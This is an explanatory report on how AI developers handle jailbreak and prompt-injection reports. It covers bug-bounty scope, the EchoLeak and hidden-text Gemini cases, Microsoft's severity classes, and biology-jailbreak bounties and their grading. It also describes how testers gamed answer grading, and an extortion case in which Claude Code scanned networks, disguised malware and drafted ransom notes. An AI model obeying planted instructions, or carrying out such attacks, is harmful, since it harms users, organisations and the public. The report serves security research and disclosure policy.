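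SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the highest base reward, $20,000, is for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search, the Gemini apps or the core Workspace applications. The same attack on a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules, earns up to $15,000. An attack that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in Google's other AI products. Google also accepts reports of theft of a model's parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, persistent denial of service and some kinds of phishing. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a payment to $30,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* at one point wrongly gives that figure as the base reward.

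Jailbreaks remained ineligible for rewards, as did alignment issues (roughly, a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend) and direct prompt injection, in which the user types instructions that override the developer's. An attack that changes someone else's account still qualifies. Google explained the exclusions more briefly than in 2024, saying that a reward programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

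Google appears to have kept this exclusion through 2026. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes an overhaul of the rewards for Android and Chrome, which left the AI programme's scope unchanged. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the developers that exclude jailbreaks.

### Are jailbreaks too numerous to fix?

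Brown and Jaycox are probably right that no company can remove every jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks* (December 2025), Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reports that every frontier model could still be jailbroken. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the network equipment company Cisco drew biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%.

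Fixing jailbreaks can still be useful even though the number of possible jailbreaks is unlimited. The number of possible fake reviews is also unlimited, and Google pays for reports of new ways to post them because each repair makes the next attempt harder. Repairs can make jailbreaking harder too. Davies found that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Needing seven hours would deter many people who are merely angry or curious, though not a determined group.

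The best evidence on what a developer can achieve comes from a July 2026 comparison by the non-profit FAR.AI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as techniques that work on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as explosives or hacking. They found none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on average for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With an expert choosing the attacks, they found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

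FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that an attacker using the same approach would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one in either of the stronger models, if one exists. It also says that every weakness found in the tests belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already defend against each class.

The cost of jailbreaking differed more than fiftyfold between Gemini and the two models that held, which is hard to explain except by the safeguards around them. If jailbreaks followed only from how language models work, all four models should have cost roughly the same to break, since they have similar ability. Safeguards can also improve in one subject alone. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, even though the successor did no better, and sometimes worse,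 in the other fields.

The two stronger models are still not secure. Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be especially effective against well-defended systems. Their tests also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the AI Security Institute found one for its cyber safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

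Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were accurate or measure their uplift, so Google could reply that nobody has shown Gemini's answers went beyond what was already possible with other tools. That would be a fair point about how much harm the 231 jailbreaks could do. It would not support the argument that jailbreaks are impractical to fix, because the comparison with Claude and GPT concerns how well the safeguards work, not what the models could do without them.

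Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, so his criticism of Google and the comparison are not independent of each other. Until recently, though, he was fairly pessimistic about building effective defences against people who want to use AI to do the most harm, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

### Reporting through the feedback button

Google wants people to report jailbreaks through the feedback functions inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that these functions record the model version, the user's context and other details that the safety teams need to diagnose the problem and train the model accordingly. This is a sensible response to the problem Brown and Jaycox described, where videos showed behavior that nobody at Google could reproduce. Google also argues, in a passage quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, that fixing content issues "requires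 long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which does not suit a bounty that promises timely rewards.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons, which let a user give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action". They got no acknowledgement and could not track what happened next. A second route is a form for legal complaints, where users explain why the content is unlawful in their country. It carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither route has a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak rather than one particular answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that repairs must take a long time, because with some techniques a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

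The most serious of these faults is that testers can't describe their method. A tester whose technique works on 40 out of 50 questions about explosives could press thumbs-down 40 times and hope that someone at Google notices what the conversations have in common. Google's abuse programme pays for methods of abuse, not for single fake reviews, but its feedback button collects only single answers. The argument about metadata doesn't require leaving out the description, because Google could let a tester flag a conversation, receive a reference number, and quote it in a written report.

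The lack of a reply also makes it hard to publish responsibly. Google asks bounty reporters for reasonable notice before disclosing a bug, but someone who has only pressed a button cannot know whether a repair is under way or when publication would be safe. Independent researchers without contacts at the developers have no other way to report. At FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, Timm and colleagues privately sent the affected companies unredacted transcripts and shared the full report with frontier developers before releasing a version without the dangerous details.

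Google does have a good reason to hesitate over paying for jailbreaks. If somebody with tools like FAR.AI's can find a universal jailbreak in Gemini for $278, a reward of a few thousand dollars would make it profitable to produce hundreds of them. Google has already had a similar problem with ordinary software bugs. In October it temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google might sensibly block the cheap jailbreaks before it offers money for new ones. In the meantime, it could accept written reports of jailbreak methods without paying for them, as companies with a vulnerability disclosure policy but no bounty do for ordinary bugs.

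## Prompt injection: a weakness of all language models that is still accepted

Nobody can remove every jailbreak or every prompt injection. Google rejects jailbreak reports partly for that reason, but Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all accept some reports of prompt injection, in which a third party plants text for someone else's AI assistant to obey. Particular cases of a weakness can therefore be worth reporting and fixing even if the weakness is inherent in the technology.

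### Why models obey planted text

Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, and the applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview. The model should treat the recruiter's request as an instruction and the CV only as data, but it receives both as one sequence of text and may follow instructions in either.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an old weakness in websites. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, a visitor who types a piece of SQL can get the database to run it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and leave a gap for the visitor's text. The database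 never treats the text in that gap as a command.

A language model has no strict separation between commands and data. SQL has a strict grammar, so a program can tell a command from a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

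Developers label the text a model receives to show whether it came from the user or from a web page or other tool. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label. A command hidden in a web page works because it reads like something a user would write. The researchers built probes to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it had assigned to a passage. The degree of confusion measured before the model began its answer predicted whether an attack would succeed.

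More training will not remove the problem completely. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that converts instructions and data into the same kind of numerical representation, unless something enforces a separation between them. Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in one memory and rely on outside enforcement to separate them. The proof rules out only perfect prevention, so attacks could still become very rare, and it does not apply to a model with a real separation built in.

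### How close developers have come

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It describes a demonstration in which a user asks the Atlas browser's agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI found this exploit using an automated attacker, a model trained to look for such exploits. The company trained a more resistant version of the agent against attacks of this kind and gave it to all Atlas users.

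David C thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Security specialists still held similar views in 2026. In May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, published guidance on AI agents. CyberScoop reports that the guidance flags prompt injection and recommends that a human approve high-impact actions. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that in June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

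Attacks succeed much less often than they used to. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and no attack worked, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The agent had two extra safeguards, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

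This is impressive, but even zero successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Anthropic wrote of an earlier model, Opus 4.5, that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". Attacks through outside material remain harder to stop than attacks typed into a chat. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks made directly through the chat and higher ones against attacks through tools and external content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

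### Microsoft's severity classification

A company that cannot eliminate prompt injection has to decide which instances to treat as vulnerabilities. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) supplemented Microsoft's ordinary rules for software bugs with guidance on grading security problems in machine learning. In August 2023, Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handles reports from outsiders, announced a severity classification for AI systems. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* sets out three new categories.

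Inference manipulation means changing a model's answer to a particular request without changing the model itself. It includes what Microsoft called "command injection", which was close to prompt injection but also covered images and other inputs. Model manipulation means tampering with a model during training, for instance by poisoning its data. Inferential information disclosure means working out something confidential from a model's answers, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

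Microsoft attached conditions to these categories. Inserting text into a prompt counts as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes the model's behaviour. A wrong answer counts only if the attacker altered a valid input in a way that consistently produces wrong outputs, with a demonstrable effect on security. A court case that a chatbot invents for a lawyer would not qualify, since nobody tampered with the lawyer's question.

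Microsoft also considers a finding out of scope if only the attacker sees the manipulated answer. It assigns a higher severity if other users see the answer directly, or if a product uses the answer to make decisions that affect them. Microsoft encourages researchers to send out-of-scope findings to the product's own feedback channel, as they would with other bugs unrelated to security.

Microsoft has since published a later, undated version of the classification, which uses the name "prompt injection" and differs from the 2023 description in several ways:

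| Finding | 2023 description | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| An injection steals another user's data or performs privileged actions for them | Higher severity, because it affects another user | Critical if the victim need not do anything; Important if the victim has to click |
| An injection only changes an answer that another user sees | Higher severity | Content-related issue |
| A user manipulates an answer that nobody else sees | Not in scope | Content-related issue |
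| Tampering with a model's training affects only the attacker | Not in scope | Low |
| Someone extracts the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | Depends on how confidential the prompt is | Not in scope |

Microsoft gives content-related issues no severity grade and assesses them separately under its principles for responsible AI. The second row shows the most important change. In 2023, misleading another user through the model's answer was enough for a higher severity grade, but the later version requires stolen data or an unauthorised action.

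### EchoLeak: an accepted report

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. More than 10,000 businesses had connected it to their systems by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could email an employee instructions that Copilot would later follow, leaking confidential information to the sender. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and a paper of the same name (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case.

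The potential victims were the employee and the employer. The attacker had no access to Copilot and needed only an email address. The employee did not have to click on anything, only ask Copilot an ordinary work question that caused it to retrieve the email. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw before Microsoft fixed it, so Microsoft graded it on what an attacker could have done.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists the components of that score. The attack worked over a network, was not complex, and required no account and no action by the victim. It could cause a serious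 loss of confidentiality and a small loss of integrity, but it did not affect availability. If the victim had needed to click once, the same formula would have given 8.2, which is rated "high" rather than "critical".

A reviewer could determine all of this from the product's design. Microsoft did not have to estimate what a thief would do with the files or whether he could have got similar ones elsewhere.

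Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft did some initial work before it deployed a full fix on its own servers in May. Customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs published its research.

The fix did not require a model that could reliably separate instructions from data. The attack had to get past several protections in succession, including a classifier for spotting injected instructions and controls to stop data leaving. Reddy and Gujral describe later changes to Copilot that strip certain links and images from outside content, and reported options that stop it using messages from outside the organisation in certain contexts. A gap in a filter is a specific fault that engineers can fix, like the missing ownership check on the online shop's invoices. The CVE identifier was for Copilot, which fits NVIDIA's view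 that such identifiers should be assigned to applications, not models.

Willison (2025), the software developer who named prompt injection, had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. He describes a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A company can remove any one of these without changing the model. David C recommends a rule from a discussion involving Willison: a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Copilot would then lose access to the company's files while it read a stranger's email. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop Copilot from using those files to answer a customer's email. People want an assistant to do that kind of work.

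### Hidden text in Gemini: a declined report

A few months later, on 18 September 2025, the security company FireTail sent Google a related report that Gemini could read text hidden from people in emails and calendar invitations, according to Cyber Security News. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail's researcher Viktor Markopoulos (writing as vict0ni), describes an invitation that looked normal in the calendar. When the invited person asked Gemini about it, Gemini gave a false organiser and meeting link, even if the person had not accepted the invitation.

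Google took no action. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, the company replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person, and that a change would not make users less prone to such attacks. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* interprets this as leaving the responsibility with the user.

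Google's answer has some merit. Anyone can already openly send an invitation under a false name, and the victim still has to believe it and act on it. In FireTail's demonstration, no data left the victim's account and nothing in the account changed without permission. Under its 2023 criteria, Google accepted hidden injections that change a victim's account or assets, but this one changed only Gemini's output to the victim.

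But hiding the text makes the deception harder to catch. People can normally inspect a suspicious invitation, whereas here the calendar shows nothing wrong and the false details come from the user's own assistant. Google does try to prevent some deception of this kind. It says Gemini replaces an unsafe web address in an email summary with a notice that it has removed a suspicious link. Google would have little reason to do this if it thought users were solely responsible for protecting themselves from deception through Gemini.

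The weakness also seems to have had a practical fix. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to strip out the hidden characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Whether a flaw can be fixed therefore does not explain why Google declined this finding or why Microsoft accepted EchoLeak, whose underlying weakness had no complete fix.

Microsoft might not have graded FireTail's finding as a vulnerability either. It would probably have received a higher severity rating under the 2023 description, because another user saw the manipulated answer, but under the later version it looks like a content-related issue.

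### Who has to be harmed

These companies mostly decide such cases by asking whether the finding harms someone other than the person typing. EchoLeak counts as a vulnerability because the attacker takes an employee's data, while a jailbreak does not, because the person who typed the prompt wanted the answer. Google excludes direct prompt injection for much the same reason, and OpenAI requires that the attacker's text hijack a victim's agent at least half the time. Harm to someone else is not always enough. In the case FireTail reported, Google also wanted harm that did not depend on deceiving that person.

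This test works well for data theft. The company has records of who owns each file, so it can tell when one has reached the wrong person. A researcher can prove the flaw with two test accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, without endangering anyone's real data. The test also spares the security team from reviewing pranks, such as a user getting his own assistant to insult him.

Microsoft's distinction works badly for misuse. A man who wants to know where his former partner goes each day could plant text in an email to her that makes her assistant send him her calendar without her clicking on anything. Microsoft's later classification would make that flaw critical. He could instead jailbreak his own assistant and have it write messages that trick her friends into telling him where she will be. Only he sees the assistant's answer, so Microsoft would have put the jailbreak out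 of scope in 2023 and would now treat it as a content-related issue. He learns the same thing about her in both cases, and in the second she may never have used the product.

The test, read literally, would count her, because she is not the person typing. The 2023 description excludes her because it treats the impact of an answer shown only to the attacker as "limited to the attacker themselves". That assumption is fair for a web page flaw that affects only the attacker's own browser, but poor for a chatbot, because the attacker can copy the answer and use it on someone else.

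Still, Microsoft could not simply extend the test to cover harm to strangers, because almost any bad answer might eventually hurt one, including instructions for opening a cheap padlock. When the assistant leaks a user's calendar, the leak is itself the harm, and two test accounts are enough to demonstrate it. When the assistant writes an attacker's messages to her friends, a reviewer would also have to judge whether the attacker could have written equally convincing ones himself.

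## Private bounties for jailbreaks that reveal biological weapons information

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude most jailbreaks from their other bounties, but both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to reveal information about biological weapons. In these private programmes, the company judges most of the potential harm in advance by choosing questions that its model must not answer. It then pays testers who get the model to answer them.

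### How the bounties work

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose who may take part, whereas the programme for cyber jailbreaks is open. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) invited people from a vetted list of biology testers and considered new applicants. For Anthropic's first round, 800 people applied, and the company invited 405 of them based on their experience, availability and ethical judgement (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

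Testers sign a confidentiality agreement and receive the questions, which they may not share. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, they also get free access to a version of its latest model with the current classifiers, for authorised testing only.

The tester then looks for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI wants a single prompt that gets every question answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Anthropic asks for a general technique, which leaves some room to adapt the wording to each question. A public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons, showed how much room. Four entrants got all eight answered, but Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) counts only one of their techniques as universal. It calls another borderline, because the entrant had to feed the model parts of the last answer and substantially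 rework the technique for some other questions.

Finally, the company grades the answers. Sharma and colleagues explain how Anthropic did this in its first round. If the forbidden question were how to bake sourdough bread, Anthropic would ask a model trained without refusals several times and list the details that recurred, such as the proportion of water and the oven temperature. If that model's answers contained eight of those details on average, a jailbroken answer would need at least four to pass. Another AI model counts the details.

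Anthropic grades the answers because a technique can get past the classifiers and still make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more direct test. Twenty-four people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology tried to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight used only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial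 could have missed a modest benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade the model's answers as much as this one did.

The grading awards points for resemblance to the unguarded model's answer, so a jailbroken answer can earn a point for repeating that model's mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers in the first round mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points through their length. Anthropic's standing programme now pays on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy.

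### Rewards since 2024

Anthropic had already run an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. In August 2024, its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a round for universal jailbreaks, in which testers attacked safeguards that the company had not yet released. Anthropic (2025) launched another such round in May 2025, then moved the participants to a new programme covering Claude Opus 4. OpenAI has run similar rounds, including the one announced in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025).

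| Date | Programme | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, private | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, public challenge | Eight, on chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, private | On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI, private | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
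| April 2026 | OpenAI, private | Five, on biology | $25,000 |
| Since July 2026 | OpenAI, standing private programme | A fixed biology challenge | $50,000 |
| Current | Anthropic, standing private programme | A confidential set on biology | $35,000 |

OpenAI's $50,000 bounty is more than six times the top reward in its public Safety Bug Bounty, but less than a third of the $172,000 that Pogorelec reports for software vulnerabilities. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that a skilled tester would need about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak, so its top payment at the time, $26,000, came to about $520 an hour. Anthropic also monitors black markets, and may pay more if it finds that universal jailbreaks are worth more than its bounty.

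Rewards this large would be riskier for Google, whose model is much cheaper to jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep large bounties affordable by limiting how many people can win them. Anthropic pays only for novel universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI's rounds in September 2025 and April 2026 offered the full reward only to the first person to succeed.

### What the testers found

OpenAI's announcements give the rules and rewards but no results, while Anthropic has published detailed results. In Anthropic's first round, 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None got all ten questions answered in even half the detail the unguarded model gave. Nine got more than six answered in at least that much detail. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes.

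This defence was less impressive than it sounds, because the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a commercial chatbot. But in the public challenge in February 2025, which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on, four people got past the safeguards after five days. Anthropic paid them $55,000.

Cunningham and colleagues report on later rounds, in which testers attacked four successive versions of the classifiers. They define a high-risk vulnerability as a technique that gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives. They count a technique as a universal jailbreak only if it gets all eight answered at that level.

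| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| The version for public use | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure.

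The version for public use, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, withstood about 1,736 hours of testing and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype. There is much less evidence that it resists attacks better than the version before it. If high-risk vulnerabilities turned up at the earlier version's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 1.7 of them, and testers would find one or none about half the time by chance (assuming the discoveries were independent).

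Anthropic has used the reports to fix weaknesses in its defenses. Testers found ways to split up or disguise harmful material so that it looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the question or only the answer. Anthropic responded with the classifier that reads both together. For simpler jailbreaks, it has a language model write many variations on the reported one and trains the classifier on them. In a trial on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty, Anthropic trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though Anthropic says putting one into service can take days.

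OpenAI argued in 2023 that problems of this kind lack a discrete fix. Retraining a classifier in an afternoon is close to one, but it has a drawback that an ordinary patch usually does not. In the same trial, wrongful refusals on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic can accept this increase more easily because the classifiers cover a narrow subject and it exempts some vetted users who need the blocked material. A classifier for every kind of fraud would inconvenience far more people.

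One report in the first round seemed to contain a universal jailbreak but turned out to involve an ordinary software bug. After the classifier correctly flagged the harmful text, a programming error let the model generate up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's safeguards report classifies jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as "legitimate vulnerabilities".

### Why one technique has to work on every question

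Anthropic expects that someone without expert training would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. A technique that works on all of these questions would therefore be more useful to them than one leaked answer, which helps with only one step. Sharma and colleagues add that beginners need reliable and detailed answers because they usually cannot tell when the model is wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly states that severe harm requires "a chain of successful steps" and describes safeguards placed along the whole chain.

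Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer, 50% of the time with half the detail and 5% of the time with less than half. With an unguarded model, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%.

For the guarded model, the calculation assumes a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one, based on the results of the most successful tester. Each step then succeeds with a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Because all 50 steps must succeed, the chance of completing the project falls to about two in a million.

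They present this as an illustration, since real steps are not independent and a person who makes a mistake can often ask the model for help and try again. Accounting for this would make the safeguards look less effective, but a technique that works at every step would still have an advantage.

The argument also applies to several prompts used together, since an attacker could use one for the first twenty steps and another for the rest. In 2025, OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered with several prompts, but it did not list that prize in 2026. When Sharma and colleagues combined each tester's reports, they found that no tester had gotten more than six of the ten questions answered in as much detail as the unguarded model gave.

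### When one answer is enough

A trained biologist may need help with only one step, and by the same arithmetic a narrow jailbreak could then greatly improve her chance of success. If she has a 95% chance of completing each of 49 steps but only a 5% chance at the remaining one, her chance of finishing is about 0.4%. A detailed answer that raised her chance at that step to 95% would raise her chance of finishing to about 8%, nineteen times higher. The same answer would also multiply a complete beginner's chance by nineteen, but that chance would still be close to zero.

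Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards report that its protection is weaker against threats that need relatively little guidance. It considers these threats less likely than those that need sustained help, but is uncertain about this. It also recognises that a beginner might get a good plan in a short session and carry it out without returning to the model.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. These cases don't show that any of the scientists was missing only one answer, but they make it harder to dismiss skilled users as hypothetical.

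It makes sense to reserve the largest reward for universal jailbreaks, because they can help many more people, including those who know least. Narrow jailbreaks still deserve attention, and neither company ignores them entirely. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success, and Anthropic's rewards in 2025 started at $1,500. But Anthropic later raised its rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for techniques that answered fewer questions, which gives testers less reason to look for narrow ones.

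A company could instead pay the full reward for a single answer that experts consider a bottleneck. That would bring in the reports most relevant to a skilled attacker, but every tester would then know which question matters most, and a careless or dishonest one could reveal it. The company could avoid this by keeping each question's weight secret and paying more for reports that include the critical answer.

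Partial reports also help find weak spots. In Anthropic's first round, more than 30 reports contained an adequate answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Whether a jailbreak counts as universal therefore depends heavily on which questions the company picks, and Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

### Where to send other reports to Anthropic

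Anthropic runs a separate bounty for security flaws in its infrastructure and code. The rules it published for that bounty in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Under those rules, people should report jailbreaks and other safety issues to a separate email address, with enough detail to replicate the problem. The biology bounty excludes ordinary software flaws, which go to the security team.

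Under its security bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to try to keep the reporter informed. The rules set no separate response time for the jailbreak address and do not mention a reward. Someone who found that the rental fraud gang's role-play prompt worked on Claude could send it there, but could not tell from the rules what would happen next. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal biological weapons jailbreaks that people come across on social media or public forums.

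### Secrecy after the fix

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they took part. Without permission, they may not disclose the questions, the models being tested, details of the classifiers, the identities of other participants or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

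Anthropic explains its agreement only as a way to protect the programme's confidentiality, and OpenAI's announcements give no reason for theirs. The safeguards report suggests a stronger reason. Anthropic considers the most important threat to be a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search, and it expects such jailbreaks to be available on at most about one day in five to ten. A tester who published a working jailbreak before the company fixed it would create the danger that the bounty is meant to reduce. Keeping the questions secret is also sensible, because they show what the company's experts think an attacker would need to know.

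These reasons are weaker once the company has fixed the jailbreak. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder eventually publishes, so that others can check the repair and look for the same weakness in their own products. In the terms of its security bounty, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing, although they must wait for its written confirmation. The biology agreement includes no expectation that testers will eventually publish. A tester who thinks a repair is inadequate can tell Anthropic but needs its consent to tell anyone else.

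A jailbreak can still be dangerous after a company blocks it, since it may work on another company's model or need only a small change to work again. But the other company would also benefit from knowing about it. Anthropic has published the general types of attack that succeeded in its public challenge, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack on its earlier classifiers and give examples. The company apparently thinks it can safely publish some information about past jailbreaks. Its terms let it publish whatever participants submit, while participants need permission to describe their own work.

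The agreement could keep the questions and working prompts secret indefinitely but let testers describe the type of weakness and whether the fix held, once a set period has passed. Anthropic could still ask for a delay if a description would help someone attack another model.

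## Help to criminal groups: what uplift looks like and how it is measured

For their biology bounties, Anthropic and OpenAI choose in advance the questions that a model must not answer. Such a list would be hard to write for extortion or fraud, because many of the individual requests look innocent. Developers learn much of what they know about how models help with these crimes by investigating accounts that criminals have already used.

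### An extortion campaign with one operator

The main case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) concerns a criminal who used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

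Claude did much of the work at every stage. It scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to connect to their employers' networks and found vulnerable ones. During break-ins, it collected passwords, identified the most important machines, and disguised the criminal's tools so that antivirus software would miss them. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes quoting those records. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

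This criminal already had some skill. Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, and the operator had given Claude a file of preferred methods. The operator lacked a team, however, and Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can now have the impact of a criminal group. Another offender in the same report lacked skill and sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller apparently could not write the encryption without Claude, but sold packages for $400 to $1,200.

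AI gave the ransomware seller a new ability, but it mainly supplied the extortionist with labour. Google excludes harm that was already possible, which would leave out most of the extortionist's gain, because hackers were stealing data and demanding ransoms long before chatbots existed.

Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity, added another detection method and sent technical details to partners. It did not estimate how many organisations the same person could have attacked without Claude.

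### A comparable case from 2026

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) judged uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. One case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to leak it.

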